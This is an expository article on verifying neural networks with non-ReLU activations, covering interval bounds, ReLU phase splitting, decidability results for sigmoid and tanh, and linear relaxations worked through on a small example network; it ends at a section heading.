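# Verifying neural networks beyond ReLU: interval bounds in place of on/off neuron status

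## What a verifier proves and two ways to describe a neuron

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish facts about trained neural networks. A verifier is a program that takes a set of inputs, usually an infinite one, and tries to prove that the network's output has a given property for every input in the set. Testing, by contrast, runs the network on one input at a time. Researchers have held a yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists thirteen tools for the latest round. The networks in that round included aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each and an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

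Many verifiers rely on the fact that a ReLU neuron, the most common kind, is always either on or off. Other kinds of neuron don't have these two states, so a verifier uses a range of possible values for each one instead.

### What a neuron computes

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then outputs σ(z), where σ is a fixed function called the activation function. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) writes a whole layer as xᵢ = σ(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where xᵢ₋₁ is the list of outputs from the previous layer, Wᵢ is the table of weights, and Bᵢ is the list of biases.

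The weights and biases are fixed after training, so each layer's pre-activations are an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, computed using only multiplication by constants and addition. If a network consisted only of these steps, it would reduce to a single affine formula, and finding its largest output over a box of inputs would take a few lines of arithmetic. All the difficulty comes from the activation function σ, and five choices of it matter here.

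- ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is max(0, z). Its graph runs flat along zero until z = 0, turns a corner there and climbs at 45 degrees. It dominates the competition's benchmarks, among them networks for collision avoidance, malware detection and image classification.
- Leaky ReLU has the same corner, but the left half slopes gently (a slope of 0.01, say) where ReLU is flat. An aerospace network with 1.8 million parameters uses it in the 2026 competition.
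- Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It passes through ½ at z = 0, where it is steepest, and flattens out towards both ends. Networks for database indexing and for power-grid planning combine it with ReLU in the same set of benchmarks.
- Tanh is the same S, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 through the origin. Its traditional place is in recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.
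- GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It looks like a ReLU with the corner rounded off, except that it dips slightly below zero on the left, to about −0.17 near z = −0.75. Its curvature also changes direction twice: *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) describes it as concave up to −√2, convex from there to √2, and concave again beyond.

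GELU and related activation functions are standard in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Some of these functions are gated, meaning they multiply one pre-activation by a function of another. The simplest gated function is the gated linear unit, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) writes as x·sigmoid(y).

ReLU and leaky ReLU are piecewise linear, with two straight pieces that meet at a known point. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU are curves with no straight segments.

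### The verification problem

A verification problem is to determine whether a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition.

The most studied property is robustness to small changes of the input. Albarghouthi's example starts from a grayscale picture, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, that a network correctly labels as a cat. The input set contains every picture in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its original brightness. The property holds if the network scores "cat" higher than "dog" for every picture in the set. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the set is a box in 784 dimensions, which sampling cannot exhaust. Competition benchmarks often use much smaller changes. The vision transformer benchmark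 allows each pixel to change by up to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

Other properties come from the application. The collision-avoidance networks select the action with the lowest score, and one property requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 whenever the network's own aircraft is fast and the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away.

A verifier can report that the property is proved, return a counterexample (an input from the set whose output breaks the property), or return "unknown" because it ran out of time or memory or its calculations were too coarse. VNN-COMP awards ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. When two tools disagree, the organisers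 accept a claimed violation if and only if it comes with a valid counterexample.

A query in VNN-LIB, the field's standard format, is a list of constraints on inputs and outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gave the format a formal syntax and semantics. In the competition, the constraints describe a violation of the property rather than the property itself, which confuses newcomers. "Satisfiable" therefore means that a counterexample exists, and "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

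A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. SobolBox, a competition entry, gives more definite answers but is not sound. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and declares a property true if that range contains no violation. The true range may be wider than the estimate, so a property declared true could be false. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

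For ReLU networks, complete methods exist, although the problem is NP-complete and the worst cases take impractically long. Completeness is harder to achieve with curved activation functions. Albarghouthi shows why with an encoding that covers the sigmoid curve with boxes. For any z between 0 and 1, the encoding allows every output between 0.5 and 0.73. This includes every output the real neuron can produce, so any property proved for the encoding also holds for the network. But it also includes outputs the neuron never produces, such as 0.7 at z = 0.1, where the true value is about 0.52. A solver may therefore find a "counterexample" that no real input produces.

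Theoretical results give some reason to think that the difficulty has causes beyond one crude encoding. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites results by Wurm that exact verification with certain activation functions, including arctan and ELU (a partly curved variant of ReLU), is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Complexity theorists generally believe that problem is harder than anything in NP. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU are not among the functions named there, so the results are only suggestive for them.

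### Phases and intervals

A ReLU neuron's phase is its on/off status. The neuron is active when z ≥ 0, and its output is then z. It is inactive when z ≤ 0, and its output is then 0. (At z = 0 both labels apply, which does no harm because the output is 0 either way.)

An interval bound on a neuron's pre-activation z is a pair of numbers [l, u] such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input under consideration. This definition doesn't depend on the activation function σ, so any neuron with a pre-activation has interval bounds, whether σ is ReLU, tanh or another function.

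For ReLU, the phases are intervals of a special kind. When z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, calling the neuron active replaces [l, u] with [0, u], and calling it inactive replaces [l, u] with [l, 0]. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this in a worked example. For a neuron with the bound [−0.6, 1.2], the verifier uses [0, 1.2] in the active case and [−0.6, 0] in the inactive case.

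Conversely, an interval determines a neuron's phase only if it lies on one side of zero. A small network in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) has four inputs u₁ to u₄, each between −1 and 1. One of its neurons has the pre-activation u₂ + 2, which lies in [1, 3], so that neuron is active for every input. Another has the pre-activation ½u₁ + u₂, which lies in [−1.5, 1.5], so that neuron can be active or inactive, depending on the input. The first neuron is called stable and the second unstable. A verifier needs to consider only one case for a stable neuron.

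Verifiers cut the input range [l, u] at zero because ReLU has its corner there. The function is the line y = z over [0, u] and y = 0 over [l, 0], so a label with two values is enough to replace the neuron with an exact linear formula. But n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Leaky ReLU also has two straight pieces, and Duong and colleagues note that their method applies equally well to it.

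For a tanh neuron, an on/off label is much less useful than for a ReLU. If z ≥ 0, the output lies between 0 and 1, but no linear formula reproduces the function over that range of inputs. Narrowing the interval for z helps. If z lies in [3, 5], tanh(z) lies between 0.995 and 1 and is almost constant. If z lies in [−0.1, 0.1], tanh(z) differs from z by less than 0.0004. An on/off label can't express either fact, and the second interval contains zero, so a ReLU with the same bounds would be undecided. An interval can also be narrowed by any amount, while an on/off status can only go from undecided to decided.

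### Computing with sets, and splitting them

Interval bounds are used within a general method called abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. The method runs a computation on simple sets instead of single numbers, and the set at each step must contain every value the real computation could produce. Albarghouthi gives the example of a neuron that computes 2x₁ + x₂ and applies ReLU, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3]. The pre-activation z is at least 2·0 + 2 = 2 and at most 2·1 + 3 = 5, so its interval is [2, 5], which ReLU leaves unchanged. This proves that the output never exceeds 5 for any of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

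The sets can be too large, though. A network that computes x + (−x) always outputs 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1]. This result cannot prove the true property "the output is at most 0.5". Abstract interpretation by itself is thus sound but incomplete, and *FAME* (2026) calls the outcome in such cases a "don't know" state. Verifiers can reduce the excess with tighter sets, for instance by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines (a linear relaxation). Passing these intervals or lines from layer to layer is called bound propagation.

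If the bounds are still too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem into subproblems that together cover the original one, then propagate bounds again in each. Branch and bound alternates these two steps. Each subproblem has an extra constraint, which usually makes its bounds tighter. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for ReLU networks as a tree in which each fork fixes the phase of one neuron. The search ends when the verifier proves the property in every subproblem, finds a counterexample in one of them, or runs out of time.

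The example from Duong and colleagues shows a few steps of this in numbers. The verifier has to prove that output y₀ exceeds output y₁. It subtracts the upper bound on y₁ from the lower bound on y₀, and a positive result proves the property. The first pass gives −0.1663, and another round of tightening raises this to −0.0942, which is still inconclusive. The verifier then splits the neuron with the bound [−0.6, 1.2]. The inactive case gives 0.0001, which proves the property in that case. The active case gives −0.0941, almost unchanged, so the verifier has to pick another neuron and split again.

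According to Ladner and colleagues, the best-performing tools in the 2026 competition use branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits, proved 544. The gap gives some idea of what splitting contributes, but not all of it is due to splitting, since the winner also ran on a graphics processor and used several other tightening techniques.

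### The example network

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], so the input set is a square. The rest of the network is

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y = σ(z₁) + σ(z₂)

All the weights are 1 or −1 and all the biases are 0. One version of the network uses σ = ReLU and the other uses σ = tanh. The pre-activations are the same in both, so any difference in how hard the two versions are to verify comes from the activation function. A typical property to verify is that y stays at or below some number c for every point of the square. Both hidden neurons depend on the same two inputs, so z₁ and z₂ cannot vary independently.

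## What on/off splitting gives a ReLU network, and where it stops

The property y ≤ 2.5 holds for the ReLU version of the example network, but interval arithmetic gives a bound too loose to prove it. Both pre-activations, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, range over [−2, 2], so each hidden neuron outputs between 0 and 2, and the bound is y ≤ 4. This bound adds the maximums of z₁ and z₂, which never occur together because z₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and z₂ only at (1, −1).

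Phase splitting, which is case splitting on the on/off status of a ReLU neuron, gets rid of such impossible combinations.

### The procedure, step by step

The verifier propagates bounds, picks an unstable neuron and makes two copies of the problem, adding the constraint z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other. Every input satisfies at least one of these constraints, so a proof for both copies is a proof for the original. In each copy, the verifier replaces the neuron with its linear formula, z or 0, and computes the bounds again. If a copy is still undecided, the verifier splits it on another unstable neuron.

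Both neurons of the example are unstable. Splitting on z₁ first, and then on z₂ where necessary, leaves three cases:

- z₁ ≤ 0. The first neuron outputs 0, so y is the output of the second neuron alone, which is at most 2. There is no need to split on z₂.
- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0. Both neurons output their pre-activations, so y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. Only the first neuron contributes, so y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

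This proves y ≤ 2.5. The figure of 2 is also the true maximum, because the network outputs 2 everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1.

The bound drops to 2 because fixing the phases turns both neurons into formulas in x₁ and x₂, and x₂ cancels when they are added. Narrower intervals alone would not have been enough. When both neurons are active, both pre-activations lie in [0, 2], and adding those intervals still gives an upper bound of 4.

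In a deeper network, a constraint on a later neuron doesn't translate directly into a constraint on the inputs, since earlier neurons may still be unstable. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neuron's constraint with a linear inequality on the inputs that every input satisfying the constraint must also satisfy. It then uses the inequality to shrink the input box, which tightens the bounds of all layers. By the paper's figures, recomputing every bound from scratch after each split would take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, compared with 0.3 seconds for re-evaluating stored bounds over the smaller box.

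### Why the search always ends with an answer

Once a verifier has fixed every neuron's phase, the network is an affine function of its input. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) write out the recursion in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. An active neuron in the first layer outputs its pre-activation, which is affine in the input, and an inactive one outputs 0. Each pre-activation in the second layer is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a bias, so it is also affine in the input. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to the output.

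Each phase is a condition on the input x. A neuron is active when an affine formula in x is at least 0 and inactive when it is at most 0. Together with the limits on the inputs, these inequalities define a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. In the example, the diagonals of the square divide it into four triangles. The output is 2x₁ on the right-hand triangle, x₁ + x₂ on the top one, x₁ − x₂ on the bottom one and 0 on the left. Three cases were enough because the case z₁ ≤ 0 covered both the left and bottom triangles.

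Finding the largest value of an affine function on a polytope is a linear program, and solvers handle these exactly (rounding errors aside) in polynomial time. If the largest value is within the limit, the verifier has proved that case. If the polytope is empty, no input produces that combination of phases, so there is nothing to prove. If the largest value exceeds the limit, the point where it occurs is an input on which the network produces that output. This counterexample is always genuine, whereas a loose encoding can return spurious ones. For the property y ≤ 1.9, the linear program for the right-hand triangle would return a point such as (1, 0), where the network outputs 2.

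A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ on/off combinations, and a linear program can settle each one. The method is complete because the search always ends with a proof or a counterexample. This argument depends on the network being linear within each combination. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) states that branch and bound gives complete verifiers only for piecewise-linear activation functions.

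### The cost

The number of possible cases doubles with each unstable neuron. If all 300 neurons of a collision-avoidance network were unstable, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. For activation functions with K linear pieces, U unstable neurons give up to Kᵁ cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is the worst case for any exact verifier that distinguishes between the pieces.

Each ReLU neuron that becomes stable halves the worst-case number of phase combinations, so verifiers put a lot of effort into finding stable neurons. In the four-neuron example of Duong and colleagues, a linear program tightened one neuron's interval from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9]. That neuron is therefore active for every input, which cuts the combinations from 16 to 8.

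The choice of neuron to split matters as well. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try several candidate splits before committing to one. In one version of their method, the verifier counts the other neurons that a split stabilises, a in one branch and b in the other, and scores the split ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilises five neurons in each branch scores about 2.3. One that stabilises nine in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8, because it leaves one branch almost as hard as before. They report solving up to 57% more problems by looking ahead, though better choices of split do not change the worst case.

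Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast algorithm for the problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have resisted one for decades. A list of the neurons' phases (on or off) can serve as the certificate, since a linear program can check it. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out that guessing the counterexample's real numbers doesn't work without a limit on their written length. They also show that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single layer. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the NP certificate to all piecewise-linear activation functions. Proving that a property holds means showing that no counterexample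 exists, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives this problem as coNP-complete.

### The phase as a 0/1 variable

Since a ReLU has exactly two phases, one variable δ with the value 0 or 1 can stand for the choice between them. The entire verification problem then fits into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with interval [l, u] and output a, Zhou and colleagues give the constraints

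a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z forces a = z. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes a ≤ 0, which forces a = 0.

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve but too permissive. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so adding the last two constraints gives 2a ≤ z + 2. Each neuron's output is then at most z/2 + 1, so y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still too loose to establish 2.5. At the input (1, 0), the linear program allows both neurons to output 1.5 with δ = 0.75, while the real neurons output 1.

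A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every actual combination of phases but excludes some of these fractional points. One example is a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, where a₁ is the first neuron's output. If the neuron is active, a₁ = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1 + x₂. If it is inactive, a₁ = 0, which is also at most 1 + x₂ because x₂ is never below −1. Similarly, a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2 without any splitting. Large networks are harder to verify, but cutting planes help there too. On the oval22 benchmark, where at most 29 properties are provable, Zhou and colleagues report 20 proofs for the branch-and-bound method β-CROWN and 25 for BICCOS, which adds cutting planes inferred during the search.

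Propositional logic solvers can search over the same two-valued variables. Duong and colleagues give each neuron a Boolean variable, true for active and false for inactive, and record each refuted combination of values as a conflict clause.

### Stability without phases

Zhou and colleagues define stability in a way that doesn't mention on and off at all. Suppose that an upper and a lower straight line enclose the activation function over the interval [l, u]. The gap of the neuron is

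gap = max over z in [l, u] of (upper line at z − lower line at z).

A neuron is stable if its gap is 0 and unstable if the gap is positive. A ReLU neuron with the interval [−2, 2] has the upper line z/2 + 1 and can have the lower line 0, so its gap is 2. Over [0, 2], both lines can be z, and the gap is 0. For any piecewise-linear function, a gap of 0 means that the interval lies within one piece, which matches the usual meaning of "stable".

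By this definition, a tanh neuron is stable only if its interval shrinks to a single point. But over an interval such as [3, 5], where tanh is almost constant, the gap is close to 0, so the size of the gap also shows how close a neuron is to being linear.

### Which activation functions have finitely many pieces

Phase splitting works for any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, each applying over a range of z. Leaky ReLU, for example, has two pieces. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) uses this form and notes that the number of pieces depends on the function, not on the network.

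The absolute value also splits into two cases. If the example network used |z| in place of ReLU, its outputs on the four triangles would be 2x₁, 2x₂, −2x₂ and −2x₁, all at most 2. The proof would need all four cases, because z₁ ≤ 0 would no longer make the first neuron's output zero. Max-pooling, an operation in image networks that outputs the largest of several numbers, needs one case per input. With four inputs there are four cases, and in each the output equals one input that is at least as large as the other three.

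Tanh can't be split into finitely many intervals on which it is linear. Its slope at z is 1 − tanh²(z). If tanh were linear on some interval, however short, its slope would be constant there, and so would tanh itself, but tanh increases everywhere. Any finite set of intervals that covers [−2, 2] includes at least one with positive width, and tanh is curved on that interval. The sigmoid can't be split this way for a similar reason, and GELU isn't linear on any interval either.

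Transformers add two more operations of this kind: softmax and the multiplication of one computed quantity by another, as in gated units. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For multiplication, if u and v both vary, uv isn't affine in them on any box, no matter how small.

In the tanh example, splitting both neurons at zero does not improve the interval bound. Before the split, y is at most 2·tanh(2), or about 1.93. When z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0, the bound is still 1.93, and the output is tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂), so x₂ does not cancel as it would with ReLU.

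### What is lost

With a curved activation function, a verifier first loses the exact answer at the end of each branch. It can divide the curve into segments and enclose each segment between two lines, and Zhou and colleagues count S segments as S pieces. Choosing a segment for every neuron again leaves a linear program, but the program describes a strip around each curve rather than the curve itself. If its solution breaks the limit, the solution may be a point that the strips allow but the network cannot produce.

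The search tree may also no longer be finite. Consider a network that takes one input x in [−1, 1] and subtracts the outputs of two identical hidden neurons, so y = σ(x) − σ(x). The output is always 0, so the property y ≤ 0 is true. With ReLU, phase splitting proves it because y is x − x if both neurons are active and 0 − 0 if both are inactive, and mixed phases are possible only at x = 0. With tanh, a verifier that bounds the neurons separately uses the upper line for the first and the lower line for the second. Its bound on y is then the gap between the lines, which is positive on every interval wider than a point. Splitting shrinks the gap but never to 0, so the search never ends. Proving y ≤ 0.01 would take only finitely many splits. The network is contrived, but the same thing can happen whenever a property holds with no margin.

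A single 0/1 variable per neuron is also no longer enough. Such a variable can record whether a tanh neuron's z lies above or below some chosen point, which need not be zero, but neither value gives a linear formula, and every further split of the same neuron needs another variable. The corresponding cutting planes are lost as well, because they depend on a fixed pair of cases. The proof of a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ above checked two linear formulas, which a curved activation doesn't have. Linear inequalities that tie several neurons together are still possible in other forms. Ferrari and colleagues use such constraints and say that their approach also works for sigmoid and tanh, although it isn't complete for them.

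### Whether any method could be complete

The failure of branch and bound doesn't rule out another complete method for sigmoid and tanh networks. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on such networks. They also connected the question to an old open problem in logic.

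Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Whether an algorithm can still do this when statements may also contain the exponential function has been an open question since the 1950s, and the 2026 *Lecture Notes* still list it as unknown. Isac and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide these extended statements if and only if an algorithm can verify networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations, where NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

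Any verification problem for a sigmoid or tanh network can be written as a statement with exponentials, because a neuron y = sigmoid(x) satisfies (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x) and tanh has a similar equation. An algorithm that decides such statements would therefore also decide the verification problem.

For the other direction, networks have to be able to express everything that Tarski's problem contains. The key is an identity that recovers the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

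sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

Logarithms give multiplication, because ln(a) + ln(b) = ln(ab), and the two together give a version of the exponential function that is enough for the proof. This direction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues leave removing it to future work. Nobody has shown that verification is as hard as Tarski's problem for networks with only sigmoid or tanh. The theorem does not cover GELU, and it does not prove verification undecidable for any network.

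Five years earlier, *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer et al., 2018) proved two results about sigmoid networks with rational weights and biases, or nearly so. One is that verification is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved conjecture concerns algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, and it would also settle Tarski's problem.

Their second result needs no conjecture but covers only networks with one hidden layer. The idea is to replace each input by its exponential. In the sigmoid version of the example, writing a for exp(−x₁) and b for exp(−x₂) gives

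y = 1/(1 + ab) + b/(a + b),

which contains no exponentials, so Tarski's original algorithm applies. The theorem also requires certain numbers to be rational, among them the exponentials of the biases and of the suitably scaled ends of the input ranges. The example misses this condition, since its inputs end at 1 and e is irrational. With inputs between −ln 3 and ln 3, about ±1.1, it would qualify. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption on the weights mild, because a tiny change to a network can satisfy it, but the proof is then about the changed network. With a second hidden layer the substitution breaks down, because exponentials of sigmoid outputs appear. They add, without giving a proof, that similar results hold for tanh.

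Products are easier in this respect because they lead to polynomial statements, which Tarski's algorithm can decide, even though no finite split makes a product linear. But the complexity is higher. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks*, exact verification with any non-linear polynomial activation function, such as z², is exactly as hard as deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution.

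These obstacles all concern exact answers, and allowing a small tolerance removes many of them. Suppose a verifier only has to decide whether the output can reach −ε, for some small positive ε, rather than 0. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that this version is NP-complete for all activation functions with bounded slope, including sigmoid. Ivanov and colleagues likewise find that verification of sigmoid networks becomes decidable when every constraint may be violated slightly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* classifies verification with a margin as NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU, as is exact verification of ReLU networks.

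## From an interval to bounds on one activation function

A verifier handles weights and biases the same way for every activation function. The only step that depends on the activation function is bounding a neuron's output σ(z), given that its pre-activation z lies in [l, u]. To support a new activation function, a developer supplies a rule that computes these bounds from l and u. The rule must be sound for every pair l and u that can occur, because a single wrong bound can lead the verifier to accept a false property as proved.

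### Bounding the output by an interval

If σ never decreases, σ(z) lies between its values at the two ends of the interval, σ(l) and σ(u). This applies to ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. In the tanh version of the example network, each pre-activation lies in [−2, 2], so each hidden neuron's output lies in [−0.964, 0.964].

GELU falls before it rises, so its lowest value on an interval may not be at either end. On [−2, 1], the end values are −0.046 and 0.841, but the function dips to −0.17 between them. The verifier therefore also evaluates the function at every turning point inside the interval and takes the smallest and largest of all these values as the bounds. GELU has one turning point, while sine has one every π. On [0, 3], sine is 0 at one end and 0.141 at the other, but it reaches 1 at π/2.

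These are the tightest possible intervals, but they lose the connection between z and σ(z). For example, knowing only that z is in [−2, 2] and tanh(z) is in [−0.964, 0.964] doesn't rule out an output of 0.964 at z = −2. In the ReLU example, the same loss led to the bound y ≤ 4 instead of y ≤ 2.

### Bounding the output by two lines

A linear relaxation keeps part of the connection, because its two lines depend on z:

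a₁z + b₁ ≤ σ(z) ≤ a₂z + b₂ for every z in [l, u].

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call such bounds sound if they hold whenever z is within its interval. The lines may cross the curve outside the interval without affecting soundness. An interval bound on the output is the special case in which both slopes are zero.

For a ReLU neuron with l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

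ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is a·z, where a can be any number from 0 to 1. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the verifier DeepPoly, proves both bounds. When z is negative, the output is 0, a·z is at most 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because z ≥ l. When z is positive, the output is z, a·z is at most z, and the upper line is at least z because z ≤ u.

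DeepPoly sets a to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The area is ½u(u − l) with a = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) with a = 1. For the neuron with the bound [−0.6, 1.2] in the earlier splitting example, these areas are 1.08 and 0.54, so DeepPoly would choose a = 1. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line, even though keeping both would be tighter, because a neuron in the next layer that adds up p such outputs would then have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds, one for each combination of lines.

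Leaky ReLU is bounded the same way. Its upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and its lower line can have any slope between those of the two pieces. For the absolute value, Shmuel and Katz allow any lower line through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1.

### Chords and tangents for sigmoid and tanh

A chord is the straight line through two points of a curve, here those at z = l and z = u. A tangent is a straight line that touches the curve at one point and has the curve's slope there. If the curve is convex (bends upwards) over the whole interval, the chord lies above it and every tangent lies below it. If the curve is concave (bends downwards), the chord lies below it and every tangent lies above it.

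Sigmoid and tanh are convex for z ≤ 0 and concave for z ≥ 0, which gives three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the upper line is the chord, and the lower line can be the tangent at any point of the interval.
- If l ≥ 0, the lower line is the chord, and the upper line can be any tangent.
- If l < 0 < u, the chord may cut through the curve, and so may a tangent.

In the last case, the chord is a sound upper line if the curve is at least as steep at u as the chord. This happens when most of the interval is on the negative side. On [−2, 0.1], for example, the chord of tanh has slope 0.51 and the curve has slope 0.99 at 0.1, so the chord is sound. If the curve is flatter at u than the chord, the verifier has to use a tangent at some point t between 0 and u instead.

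Checking such a tangent takes a single comparison, at z = l. To the right of zero the curve is concave, so the tangent lies above it. To the left of zero the curve is convex, so the height of the line above the curve is a concave function of z, which takes its smallest value over [l, 0] at one of the two ends. The line is already high enough at z = 0, so the tangent is sound exactly if it is at or above the curve at z = l. The rules for lower lines are the mirror image, with l and u exchanged.

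DeepPoly has a simpler rule that needs no search for t. On an interval across zero, Singh and colleagues take the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. They draw two lines with this slope, the upper one through the right end of the curve and the lower one through the left end. Sigmoid and tanh both flatten out away from zero, so the curve is at least this steep throughout the interval. Going left from u, the curve therefore drops at least as fast as the upper line and stays below it.

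Taking the smaller slope is essential. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for tanh that always uses the tangent at u as the upper line when the interval crosses zero. On [−2, 2] this is sound and coincides with DeepPoly's line. On [−2, 0.1], however, the tangent at 0.1 equals −1.98 at z = −2, where tanh is −0.964, so the line is below the curve there. (Their software may not follow the printed formula.) The paper's sigmoid rule avoids this problem by using two lines parallel to the chord, one touching the curve from above and the other from below.

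### Tanh on [−2, 2]

The chord of tanh over [−2, 2] is 0.482z. At z = 2 the curve's slope is 0.071, less than the chord's, so the chord isn't a sound upper line. At z = 1 the chord gives 0.482, which is below tanh(1) = 0.762.

At t = 1, the slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(1) = 0.420, and the tangent's intercept is 0.762 − 0.420 = 0.342. At z = −2, the line 0.420z + 0.342 equals −0.498, which is above tanh(−2) = −0.964, so the line is a sound upper bound. The tangent at t = 0.5 is steeper, 0.786z + 0.069. It equals −1.504 at z = −2, which is below tanh(−2), so it is not a sound upper bound.

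Between these two is a borderline tangent that passes exactly through the left end of the curve. Its point of contact solves

tanh(t) − (1 − tanh²(t))·(t + 2) = tanh(−2),

which gives t ≈ 0.77. The line has slope 0.582 and intercept 0.199. Tangents at points between 0 and 0.77 are unsound, and tangents at points from 0.77 to 2 are sound, so this is the steepest sound tangent. Among lines through the left end of the curve, it is the least steep one that is sound, because a flatter line would cut through the curve near 0.77.

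The equation has no simple solution formula, but a program can find t by bisection. It should round t up, since a slightly larger t is still sound and a slightly smaller one is not. Rounding the line's coefficients can also make the bound unsound. For example, the line 0.58z + 0.2 runs about 0.0003 below the curve near z = 0.77. Raising the intercept to 0.201 fixes this.

Because tanh is symmetric about the origin, each lower line has the same slope as its upper line and the opposite intercept, for example 0.420z − 0.342. The table compares five sound upper lines, with rounded values.

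| Upper line for tanh on [−2, 2] | Slope | Intercept | Value at z = 2 | Area between line and curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from the interval bound | 0 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 3.86 |
| Tangent at 2, the rule of Singh and colleagues | 0.071 | 0.823 | 0.964 | 3.29 |
| Tangent at 1 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 1.182 | 1.37 |
| Parallel to the chord, the sigmoid rule of Vertovec and colleagues | 0.482 | 0.283 | 1.247 | 1.13 |
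| Tangent at 0.77 | 0.582 | 0.199 | 1.362 | 0.80 |

### Which sound line to use

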